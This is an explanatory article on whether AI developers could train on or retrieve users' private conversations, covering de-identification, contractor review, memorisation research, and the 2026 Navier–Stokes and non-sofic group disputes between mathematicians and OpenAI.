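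De-identification is meant to protect the person who wrote the text. OpenAI has published a tool for this called Privacy Filter, a small language model that reads a passage and labels the parts to mask. OpenAI (2025) describes its purpose as masking personal information in training data. The published version looks for eight kinds of item:

- names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of private individuals
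- private web addresses and dates
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

OpenAI illustrates the tool with an email about a product launch. The filter masks the names, launch date, project file number and contact details, but still shows that someone is planning a launch and has revised the timeline. In the mathematician's draft, it would mask the signature and leave the sentence about counting modulo 3, because a mathematical method doesn't fit any of the eight categories.

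OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 98.08% of the personal information in a corrected version of a standard benchmark, but even a filter that missed nothing would leave the mathematics in place. Removing the ideas too would defeat the purpose, since a developer trains on a technical conversation largely for its technical content. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter isn't an anonymisation tool. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes a similar approach of separating chats from the user's ID and filtering or obscuring sensitive data.

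Andreas Thom, the group theorist in the non-sofic dispute, has argued that removing a name from an idea doesn't remove its intellectual content. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* adds that an unusual idea can identify its author to anyone in the field. If only three people work on a problem and only one of them counts modulo 3, specialists can recognize that person's work without a name.

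Separating a conversation from its account also makes an investigation harder, because the company can no longer find every copy by looking up the user. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also commits the company not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. Investigators could still search for distinctive sentences from the draft, but that works poorly if the company has kept only a summary or a paraphrase.

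### People who read conversations

On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which reported, based on leaked details, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve its models. Internal documents showed them training the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

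The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, and Google describes reviewers who assess Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over the practice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

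These people may read many conversations but only a small share of the total. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, or about 18 million a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each had just one conversation a week, the contractors would see about one conversation in 2,600. Someone with 50 conversations about a theorem would then have roughly a 2% chance that a contractor read at least one. This assumes that conversations are selected at random, which is doubtful. If OpenAI wanted to improve its models at mathematics, it would have reason to choose long technical conversations far more often.

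A human reader could also leak a user's work without any model being trained on it. A contractor with the right background could recognise that the remark about counting modulo 3 solves an open problem and tell somebody. Cox's report contains no example of this. OpenAI states that it monitors and logs all access to user content, so such a leak would be easier to trace than one through training.

### From the text to what a model learns

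A company's terms usually allow it to use much more data than it does. A person or program has to select a conversation before it can reach a model. The selection might favour conversations that are long, received feedback, or cover a subject where the model is weak. A conversation containing a good mathematical draft could meet all three criteria.

If the company trains on the draft itself, training adjusts the parameters, $\theta$, to make the draft's wording more probable, which pushes the model towards writing "modulo 3" after a description of the problem. In post-training, however, developers often score the model only on the chatbot's replies and treat the user's words as given. The model then learns how to respond to someone who has already supplied the remark. That is less useful to somebody who hasn't thought of it, unless the chatbot repeats the idea in its reply, as chatbots tend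 to do.

A rating passes on less. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the model's reply, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that reply more probable. A thumbs-up makes $r$ positive, so the update makes similar replies more likely. The rating is a single number that contains none of the draft's mathematics, but the update is also calculated from the reply, which may restate the draft's key step. The CyberSec Guru calls this kind of influence "distilled capability", meaning that the model learns to use a technique routinely without retaining any sentence of the original.

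A model can learn more of an idea from summaries and synthetic problems based on a conversation than from the conversation itself. Suppose a program turns the draft into an exercise that asks for a proof of the lemma and keeps the counting argument as a reference solution. The exercise leaves out the remark about counting modulo 3, so the model has to produce that step itself to earn the reward. Over many attempts, training reinforces whichever approach succeeds, and the model learns to propose counting modulo 3 without a hint. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* confirms that the company uses its models to generate synthetic prompts and other training material, but doesn't specify whether any of it is based on users' conversations.

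Each path would leave a different record inside the company, if it keeps such records.

| Path | What could survive of the remark | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the conversation | Its wording, and perhaps the idea | The contents of each training set, and the checkpoints trained on it |
| Ratings and corrected replies | A preference for answers that use the idea | The reviewer's task, with the conversation and the date |
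| Summaries | The idea in different words | The summarising program's input and output |
| Synthetic problems | The idea as a solution to be found | The source text behind each problem |
| Automatic rewards | A habit of trying the approach | The problem set, the scoring rule and the logged attempts |
| Memory, files or search | The complete text, while it is in the input | A log of everything the software retrieved during the run |

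A developer could search the first of these records for the draft in good faith and find nothing, even though a synthetic problem based on it had been used in training under another name. A developer who denies that the draft was in its "training data" therefore needs to specify whether that term includes derivatives.

### Reading the draft while working

ChatGPT's memory feature, one form of run-time access, can carry details from one conversation into another, and its setting is separate from the one for training. A mathematician who turns training off may therefore still see the chatbot mention a lemma from a conversation last month. This is poor evidence of a leak, because memory is meant to personalise replies for the same user.

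The draft could reach a model working on the company's own project only if someone connected that model to stored conversations or the draft was somewhere the model could search. The draft could become searchable by accident. ChatGPT and Gemini users can share conversations through links, and a publicly accessible page may end up in a stored copy of the web, as may a code repository that a coding agent publishes for its user. As for connected services, Anthropic excludes the raw content of a linked Google Drive from training, but not passages that somebody copies into the chat.

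This path needs only one copy of the remark. The model can apply it as soon as the software retrieves it, without having memorised it.

### How much exposure a model needs

Training on a draft once is much weaker exposure. Twelve pages of mathematics are perhaps 8,000 tokens, less than a billionth of GPT-6 Astra's training text, which has more than 10 trillion tokens. The same draft would make up a share about 10,000 times as large in a post-training set of one billion tokens.

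OpenAI states that its models do not store copies of their training data, and compares them to a teacher who can explain a subject without having memorised the books. This is accurate about the model files, but a model can still reproduce a text from its parameters, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The comparison should also worry mathematicians more than it reassures them, because a model that had learned a trick from their unpublished work could use it, as a teacher could.

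Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the exact words. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. The share of passages a model could complete grew steadily with the logarithm of three quantities: the model's size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share completed by about 19 percentage points.

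Repetition in the training data has a particularly strong effect on how often a model reproduces a text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models produced a sequence with ten copies about a thousand times as often as one with a single copy. People paste in drafts repeatedly, so thirty sessions on successive versions of a paper could leave thirty near-copies of its main lemma. OpenAI says it looks for duplicates and removes them, but its search may miss a lemma revised with new notation.

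These experiments measured recitation, but a model can recite a text without being able to use its ideas, and vice versa. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of invented people and asked questions about them. A model that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but failed almost completely to answer questions about its facts. Models trained on several wordings of the same facts could answer. This suggests that ten paraphrases of a leaked draft, of the kind that summaries and synthetic data produce, could help a model use the draft's ideas more than ten identical copies would. The paraphrases would also be harder to detect, because no single wording would stand out.

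Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) also tested brief exposure in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about invented facts into a model's training data and tracked the probability the model assigned to those facts. Each exposure raised the probability a little, and the gain then faded as training continued on other text. The effect of training on a draft once, early on, would therefore tend to fade, but it would have less time to do so if the exposure came shortly before the developer saved the checkpoint.

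These experiments are only indirect evidence about mathematics. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones memorise more from the same exposure. The facts were also simple, such as where an invented person was born. None of the experiments tested whether a model trained once on a new proof technique could apply it to a different problem. The First Proof results come closer, since several AI systems adapted Richard Schwartz's published argument about Möbius bands to a new variant. But that argument was in a journal, so the systems could have been trained on it many times or looked it up. Training once on a private draft probably has a small effect on average. That is not very reassuring, because the route to a proof can fit into one sentence, and a developer may run thousands of agents when only one has to try it.

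### The delay between a conversation and a checkpoint

A conversation can affect a model through training only after the company has collected, filtered and selected it and the training program has processed it. Let $L$ be the shortest time in which all of this can happen. A conversation on day $c$ can affect a checkpoint saved on day $k$ only if

$$c + L \le k.$$

GPT-6 Astra's European release came 28 days after its data collection ended. That is a poor estimate of $L$ because companies usually test a finished model before release, and their staff can use it in the meantime.

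A project that changes checkpoints partway, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort did, has more than one cutoff date. If $L$ is ten days, a checkpoint saved on September 1, the day that effort began, could reflect conversations up to August 22, and one saved on September 4 could reflect conversations up to August 25. If the decisive idea appeared only after the switch, investigators would have to examine the data for the later checkpoint as well.

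Continued training shortens the delay only if it includes new user data. A model trained for those three days on a fixed set of mathematics problems gets better without any data from what users typed that week. A sudden improvement after a change of checkpoint could therefore come from a leak or from ordinary training.

The delay can also last for years. Anthropic's five-year limit on de-identified data leaves time for several generations of models. Thom turned off training on his ChatGPT conversations on June 29, 2026, but OpenAI's opt-out gives no assurance that his earlier conversations were excluded from training after that date.

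## Two disputes of 2026: Navier–Stokes and non-sofic groups

Thom and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, each spent months putting unpublished work into OpenAI's tools and then saw the company announce a closely related result. Buckmaster had been studying the equations of fluid motion with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Thom and Buckmaster both asked OpenAI whether it had trained a model on their sessions and whether the model could read those sessions while working on the problem.

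### How a fluid can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

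A solution "blows up", or forms a singularity, if the fluid starts out moving smoothly but its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could prove whether they always stay smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Setting the viscosity to zero gives the simpler Euler equations, and specialists often work on both.

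Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the problem, which offers four ways to settle it.

| Option | Space | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extends forever in all directions | None | Every smooth starting motion stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats periodically | None | Every smooth starting motion stays smooth |
| C | Extends forever in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown |
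| D | A box that repeats periodically | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown |

Options A and C could both be true, because a fluid left alone might always stay smooth even though a suitable push can make it blow up. OpenAI proved C and D, which settles the prize problem as Fefferman wrote it but leaves open whether a fluid left alone can blow up.

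Allowing a force may look like cheating. Anyone can write down a velocity $u$ that becomes infinite at noon, put it into the equation and solve for the force that would produce it:

$$f = \partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\,\Delta u + \nabla p.$$

Normally this $f$ also becomes infinite at noon, so the force itself creates the singularity. The official statement rules that out by requiring $f$ to be smooth. The terms on the right must therefore grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth $f$. An unforced blowup is a stronger result than a forced one, because zero is also a smooth force.

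Most researchers looked for singularities using computers. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and similar techniques then dominated the field. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in a 2021 doctoral thesis, written under Diego Córdoba in Madrid. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba combine an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. The force for each layer was smooth but the combined force was not, so the remaining step was to build a cascade that kept the combined force smooth.

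### From the first proof to two announcements

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the problem at that point. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster writes that they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Progress was slow for most of a year. Then, on August 15, 2026, they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, a related model of fluid motion. They had already done the same for a fluid moving through a porous material.

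They believed they had proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they hadn't finished checking the proof in Lean. They had not solved the prize problem, so their Codex sessions could have supplied an approach and a solution to a related problem, but not a finished proof of option C or D.

The two sides' accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
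|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain forced blowup for Euler | |
| August 22 | Check the proof in Lean | |
| August 28 | | Starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and begins its effort |
| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician replies, asks for details and offers computing power |
| September 5 | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
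| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks twice with OpenAI | Completes the Lean check and asks Buckmaster for a call |
| September 7 | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| September 8 | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

A language model had written the Euler proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making it readable. They published early because they had heard that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for its quality.

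In his email of September 3, Buckmaster tried to correct a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. He explained that the work was a personal collaboration, and that he and Alpöge would soon post results they were confident in. He did not mention Euler or Navier–Stokes, but anyone who looked him up would have found that he specialised in fluid equations. OpenAI says it realised only later whom the rumour was about.

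Neither side disputes that OpenAI's effort began after the rumour reached it. On September 6, Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and for some time he got no direct answer. Eventually, he writes, OpenAI agreed that it had been in the previous few days, after information about his work had reached the company.

### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others of similar importance. The groups of agents its researchers assigned to options C and D looked for a forced blowup from the start, because those options allow a force. Buckmaster has called the word "forced" a "bright red flag". He knew of almost nobody else working on that route and thought a model was unlikely to arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. The official options are enough to explain why the agents considered a smooth force, but not how they knew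 what to do with it.

The researchers also set some easier problems, including the unforced Euler problem. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. The company then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.

By OpenAI's figures, the Navier–Stokes proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Since the proof came on September 5, they started between about 8 a.m. on September 1 and 8 a.m. on September 2. The Euler proof appeared no sooner than about 50 hours after the start, on September 3 at the earliest. OpenAI says the Euler proof led it to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, which some of its agents were already working on. That concentrated push therefore lasted at most about 38 hours and began no earlier than the day of Buckmaster's email.

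The agents could run code and read the stored copy of the web. They used that copy on September 5, so it could not have included the papers that Buckmaster and Alpöge first posted on September 7. The papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been public for years, so the agents may well have had access to the start of the forced route.

While the work was under way, the researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI states that these follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and that the group that found the proof received such guidance.

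Buckmaster says that OpenAI showed him a prompt on September 6 and at first told him that the model had just received the problem statement. He says he learned during the calls that a whole team had been at work, that the model had started with easier problems, and that Codex had written the prompt. In its published account, OpenAI mentions the easier problems, the use of Codex and the scale of the effort, and says that it offered the pair access to all of its prompts and, later, to the proof.

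The prompts are a small part of the record. While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, which would take one person nearly 1,000 years to read nonstop. Work on all the problems produced about 300 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI mathematician who joined the calls with Buckmaster, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the same number of tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

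In the solution, a fluid that starts at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching like spaghetti as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The written proof is 166 pages long, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to turn it into a form that Lean could check. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the Clay institute considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

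### What each side says about the Codex sessions

Buckmaster writes that he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer.

In his public statement, he says he had not yet seen OpenAI's proof and didn't know what the model had done or whether OpenAI had used the pair's data. He writes that he is accusing nobody and is only setting out what OpenAI told and offered him, and when. The statement is good evidence about the conversations, from one participant, but it contains no evidence that a draft reached the model.

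In a statement on September 8, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work or accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but it didn't rule out that de-identified data had helped. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, repeated to reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data for this purpose, according to The Next Web. His denial didn't settle whether OpenAI had trained on the pair's data.

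The August 28 start of training doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI was using the new model on open problems four days later, and training a large model from scratch usually takes weeks or months, so the company was probably refining an existing model. If so, the pair's sessions could have affected the model's parameters in the new round of training or earlier, and a check limited to data added after August 28 would miss any earlier effect.

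OpenAI's later denial, reported by Smithsonian Magazine, does cover training, but only on one mathematician's Codex prompts from the previous two months. That period runs from about early July to early September, so it includes the breakthrough of August 15 and the Lean check a week later. If the denial is true, it rules out training on that person's sessions from the most valuable weeks. It doesn't cover the earlier part of the project, which had lasted most of a year, or any sessions the other mathematician ran from a separate account. The early sessions matter less because the pair didn't yet have the Euler proof, but they may have contained ideas about which approaches to drop.

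The company also defended itself by saying that the proofs "differ significantly" and that even the Euler results are different theorems, since the pair's has a force and its own has none. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes a press briefing at which Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means. But the magazine reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. The written statement and the briefing are compatible, because two long proofs can share a method and still differ in most of their details. However, a reader of the written statement would think the proofs had less in common.

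The shared method has a public source. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's side also relied heavily on their work. The mathematician Riehl (2026) checked a recollection of OpenAI's paper against archived copies and found that OpenAI had replaced the first version on the evening of September 8, Greenwich time. That version was a page shorter and cited neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

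The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster alleged Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. The pair had already proved their Euler theorem when OpenAI's effort began, and they have not claimed the full Navier–Stokes result. The disagreement is about whether their drafts helped OpenAI's model.

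### What a non-sofic group is

Thom's case concerns a different field and an earlier model. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The integers form a group under addition, and so do the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. These shuffles are called permutations, and $\mathrm{Sym}(n)$ is the group of all permutations of $n$ objects. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

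To make "closely" precise, define the distance between two permutations $\sigma$ and $\tau$ as the share of objects that they send to different places:

$$d(\sigma,\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \sigma(i)\neq\tau(i)\,\}.$$

A group $G$ is sofic if, for every finite set $F$ of its elements and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $n$ and a map $\varphi$ from $G$ to $\mathrm{Sym}(n)$ such that

$$d\big(\varphi(g)\varphi(h),\,\varphi(gh)\big) < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } g, h \in F,$$

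$$d\big(\varphi(g),\,\varphi(h)\big) > 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{for all distinct } g, h \in F.$$

The first condition requires that combining the permutations for two elements gives nearly the same result as the permutation for their product. The second requires that the permutations for different elements send almost every object to different places, which prevents the map from assigning the same permutation to every element.

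A dial shows why the whole numbers are sofic. Take the numbers from −3 to 3 and a dial with 1,000 positions, and let each number $k$ stand for turning the dial by $k$ steps. Turning by 2 and then by 1 is the same as turning by 3, and different numbers in the set always move a given position to different places, so the finite dial imitates this piece of an infinite group without error.

A non-sofic group contains some finite piece that permutations can't imitate beyond a certain accuracy, however many objects they act on, so proving that a group is non-sofic requires ruling out such imitations at every size. In *On sofic approximations of Property (T) groups*, Kun (2016) called the existence of a non-sofic group a major open problem and noted that mathematicians widely believed one existed. OpenAI's proof settled the question, and others soon built on that proof. MathWorld lists a torsion-free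 example by Francesco Fournier-Facio and a paper by Kun and Thom, both from August 2026, and a family of further examples by Kıvanç Ersoy from October.

### Thom's published work and the step that was missing

The permutations that imitate a group can be drawn as a network in which each object is a point, and lines connect it to the points where the group's basic operations send it. Gábor Kun, of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, studied these networks for groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity that some infinite groups have. He proved that such a network splits into separate expanders after changes to a negligible part of it.

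An expander is a network that is hard to cut in two. There is a constant $c > 0$ such that any set $A$ containing at most half of the points has at least $c\,|A|$ lines leading out of it. If $c$ is 0.1, such a set of 1,000 points has at least 100 lines leading out.

Kun and Thom then found that when the whole network is a single expander, the imitation becomes so rigid that any group commuting with the original one must itself have good finite approximations. (Two groups commute if the order in which they act makes no difference.) This result was in print well before the dispute. Thom refers to a 2019 paper, and *On non-isomorphic universal sofic groups* (2024), which he co-wrote, surveys the method.

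Kun's theorem gives many separate expanders, but the Kun–Thom theorem needs a single one. The Rényi Institute explains that OpenAI's model developed a new way to match the separate expanders and extract a single one from them. The proof is by contradiction. If the group were sofic, its network would split into expanders, and the matching step would produce one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. The theorem would then require a certain commuting group to have good finite approximations. But the model had chosen that group to be a copy of Thompson's group $V$, which doesn't have them.

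Thom (2026) writes in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that his first reaction, on August 1, was astonishment and some happiness that the earlier work played a decisive part. He had long hoped for such an application but hadn't found the right setting. He calls the model's use of the rigidity theorem "really clever", although in his view the short proof of that step needed no new techniques.

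Thom's first concern was credit. OpenAI had written in its announcement of "no progress" on the problem in the last decade, yet the proof depended on his and Kun's 2019 paper. Thom complained to Bubeck and to Mark Sellke, the OpenAI mathematician who had earlier helped find the overlooked Erdős solutions. Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the announcement.

### Thom's two questions and OpenAI's reply

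In the same email, Thom said that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent the preceding months discussing "the expander matching problem" and extensions of the work with Kun with ChatGPT. He asked whether those conversations had been part of the training data or accessible to the model's reasoning process. He had a particular reason to ask, because few people had expected this approach to solve the problem. More promising approaches came from the theory of quantum games, which had already led to a negative answer to the Connes embedding problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional algebras.

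Sellke's whole answer on this point was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom let the matter rest at first, reasoning that the techniques were public and so a model's use of them was no evidence that it had learned them from him. That is right for the theorems he had published. It is less convincing for the matching step, which is the part the Rényi Institute describes as new, and Thom's name for what he was discussing with ChatGPT suggests the same subject or one close to it. But he doesn't say that he or his colleague had found the model's argument, and his remark that he had lacked the right setting suggests that they had not. A leak from these sessions would most likely have given the model a question worth asking, or some partial attempts, rather than a solution.

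Thom changed his mind in September, after reading OpenAI's statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge, which denied direct access outright but did not do the same for training. His own email had asked about the two separately, and he could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or just direct access. On Mastodon he called Sellke's answer "plainly dishonest", according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). In a longer guest post on Terence Tao's blog on September 11, he called it "materially misleading", whatever its intent.

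Given the dates, training could have played a part. The proof was circulating by July 31, so anything Thom typed before he opted out on June 29 had at least a month to pass through OpenAI's systems. The relevant checkpoint is older than the publicly released GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI was still collecting data for the released model on August 6, after the proof had appeared. Thom's opt-out applied only to his own account, so whether his colleague's conversations could be used for training would depend on the colleague's settings.

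Sellke's denial and OpenAI's later caution may both be accurate. They concern different people, models and months, and someone at OpenAI may have checked that no conversation from Thom or his colleague had entered the training data. As The CyberSec Guru points out, Sellke and Bubeck are also strong mathematicians who could have seen the promise of the Kun–Thom papers without reading anybody's chats. But Sellke could have written the same sentence either because someone had searched the training data or because he assumed OpenAI doesn't do such things, and Thom had no way to tell which.

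Thom has not claimed that OpenAI used his conversations. He wants the company to give the basis for its denial, including the privacy settings that applied, the datasets and checkpoints involved, and what it means by de-identified data "derived from usage". Notebookcheck reported that, as of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

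## What a developer could learn from a leak or a rumour

If a draft by Thom or Buckmaster had entered OpenAI's training data, nobody at the company would have learned anything from that alone, because training changes a model's parameters without producing a list of what the model can now do. To notice the leak, staff would have had to pose the right problem, see something odd in the response and work out what had caused it.

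### Possible signs of a leak

If a model solves one problem but fails on others that look just as hard, the solution may have leaked, or the problem may have been easier than people thought. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks from the 1970s, by combining and extending methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. An easy solution can then go unnoticed for decades.

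The number of problems a lab attempted also matters. On August 1, 2026, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published solutions to ten long-stalled problems, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, without revealing how many others it had tried at that price. If it had tried 1,000, the ten successes would look like flukes, even without a leak. The lab knows how many it tried, but outsiders usually don't.

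Another possible sign is that repeated attempts keep taking the same route, but it is a weak one because models tend to repeat themselves anyway. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the results of experiments, then repeated the identical requests. The repeat forecasts had an average correlation of 97% with the originals, even though Vivalt had excluded papers whose findings were already public. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort also received summaries of one another's best ideas, so agreement among them would be even weaker evidence.

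Models from different companies can also find the same solution. After OpenAI's model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, Anthropic employees gave the problem to isolated copies of their own model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the copies often took a different route but also found OpenAI's.

Sometimes several groups reach a result at almost the same time because their models have become good enough. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that two teams submitted papers three hours apart on encryption that uses quantum physics to prevent copying. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra but took different approaches. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption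 about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI released its own refutation at about the same time. A general rise in capability explains such coincidences well, although a rumour that reaches both groups could also contribute.

High confidence is a poor sign of a leak because models are often confident and wrong. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the outcomes of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models were right 14–26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

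In Vivalt's study, the models' uncertainty estimates were more accurate. They gave ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75–83% of the time. But even reliable confidence is evidence only that an answer is right, not of how the model arrived at it. The confidence can be justified whether the model worked out the answer or was trained on a journal article or a stranger's draft that contained it.

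A lab might also notice that its model knows an obscure method in detail, but a method that few specialists know may still be public. The forced route to Navier–Stokes was obscure. According to Scientific American, most experts write the equations without the force because they assume it makes no difference to whether a fluid can blow up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had nevertheless published their method, and a training set can include neglected papers as easily as famous ones.

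The lab could ask the model whether it recalls a result. Vivalt had the models flag any result they recalled, and they flagged none from the 39 papers in the study. They did flag results from some papers that Vivalt had excluded because the findings were already public, so asking can identify results a model has seen. Private drafts are harder to detect this way, because a model may have trained on a draft only once and may have learned the idea without learning where it came from.

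### How often an alarm would be right

Imagine that a lab tests its model on 100 open problems and that drafts solving two of them have leaked into its training data. The lab has a warning signal that fires on half of the leaked problems and on 5% of the others. On average, it will get one true alarm ($2 \times 0.5$) and about five false ones ($98 \times 0.05 = 4.9$). The probability that a given alarm indicates a leak is

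$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17.$$

The signal is informative, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but about five in six alarms are false because leaks are rare. The lab will also miss one of the two leaks on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

Combining signals helps if they are independent. If a second signal had the same error rates and both flagged a problem, the probability of a leak would rise to about 67%. But the signs described above tend to appear together even when there is no leak. When a problem suits a model, the model may solve it, take the same route each time and express high confidence. Counting these as separate evidence would overstate the probability of a leak.

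The error rates here are invented, and a real lab would struggle to measure its own because it would need a set of problems it knew had leaked. It could create one by training a model on solutions to sealed problems, but a complete solution added on purpose may affect a model differently from a half-finished draft included by accident.

However, a lab that only wants to solve problems doesn't need to know whether its model's results come from a leak or from ability. All six alarms mark problems on which the model is doing unusually well. If four of those problems really are within reach, it makes sense to put more computing power into all six. A leak could therefore lead a lab to shift its computing power without anyone recognising the leak.

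OpenAI followed this logic when it moved agents to Navier–Stokes after they succeeded with Euler. Nothing indicates that the Euler proof came from a leak, but the success would have justified the same move even if it had.

### Forecasting results from public information

A lab may also anticipate a result by forecasting it from public information. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well models can do this.

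Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, gave it a paper search tool and tested it on 1,585 new pairs. It chose correctly 77% of the time. To prevent contamination, they used only test pairs in which at least one idea came out after GPT-4.1's training cutoff of June 1, 2024. They also limited the search tool to papers from before that date and left experimental results out of the descriptions.

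Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing. A model can therefore hold useful information about future results that ordinary questions don't reveal, and a developer is better placed than a user to extract it.

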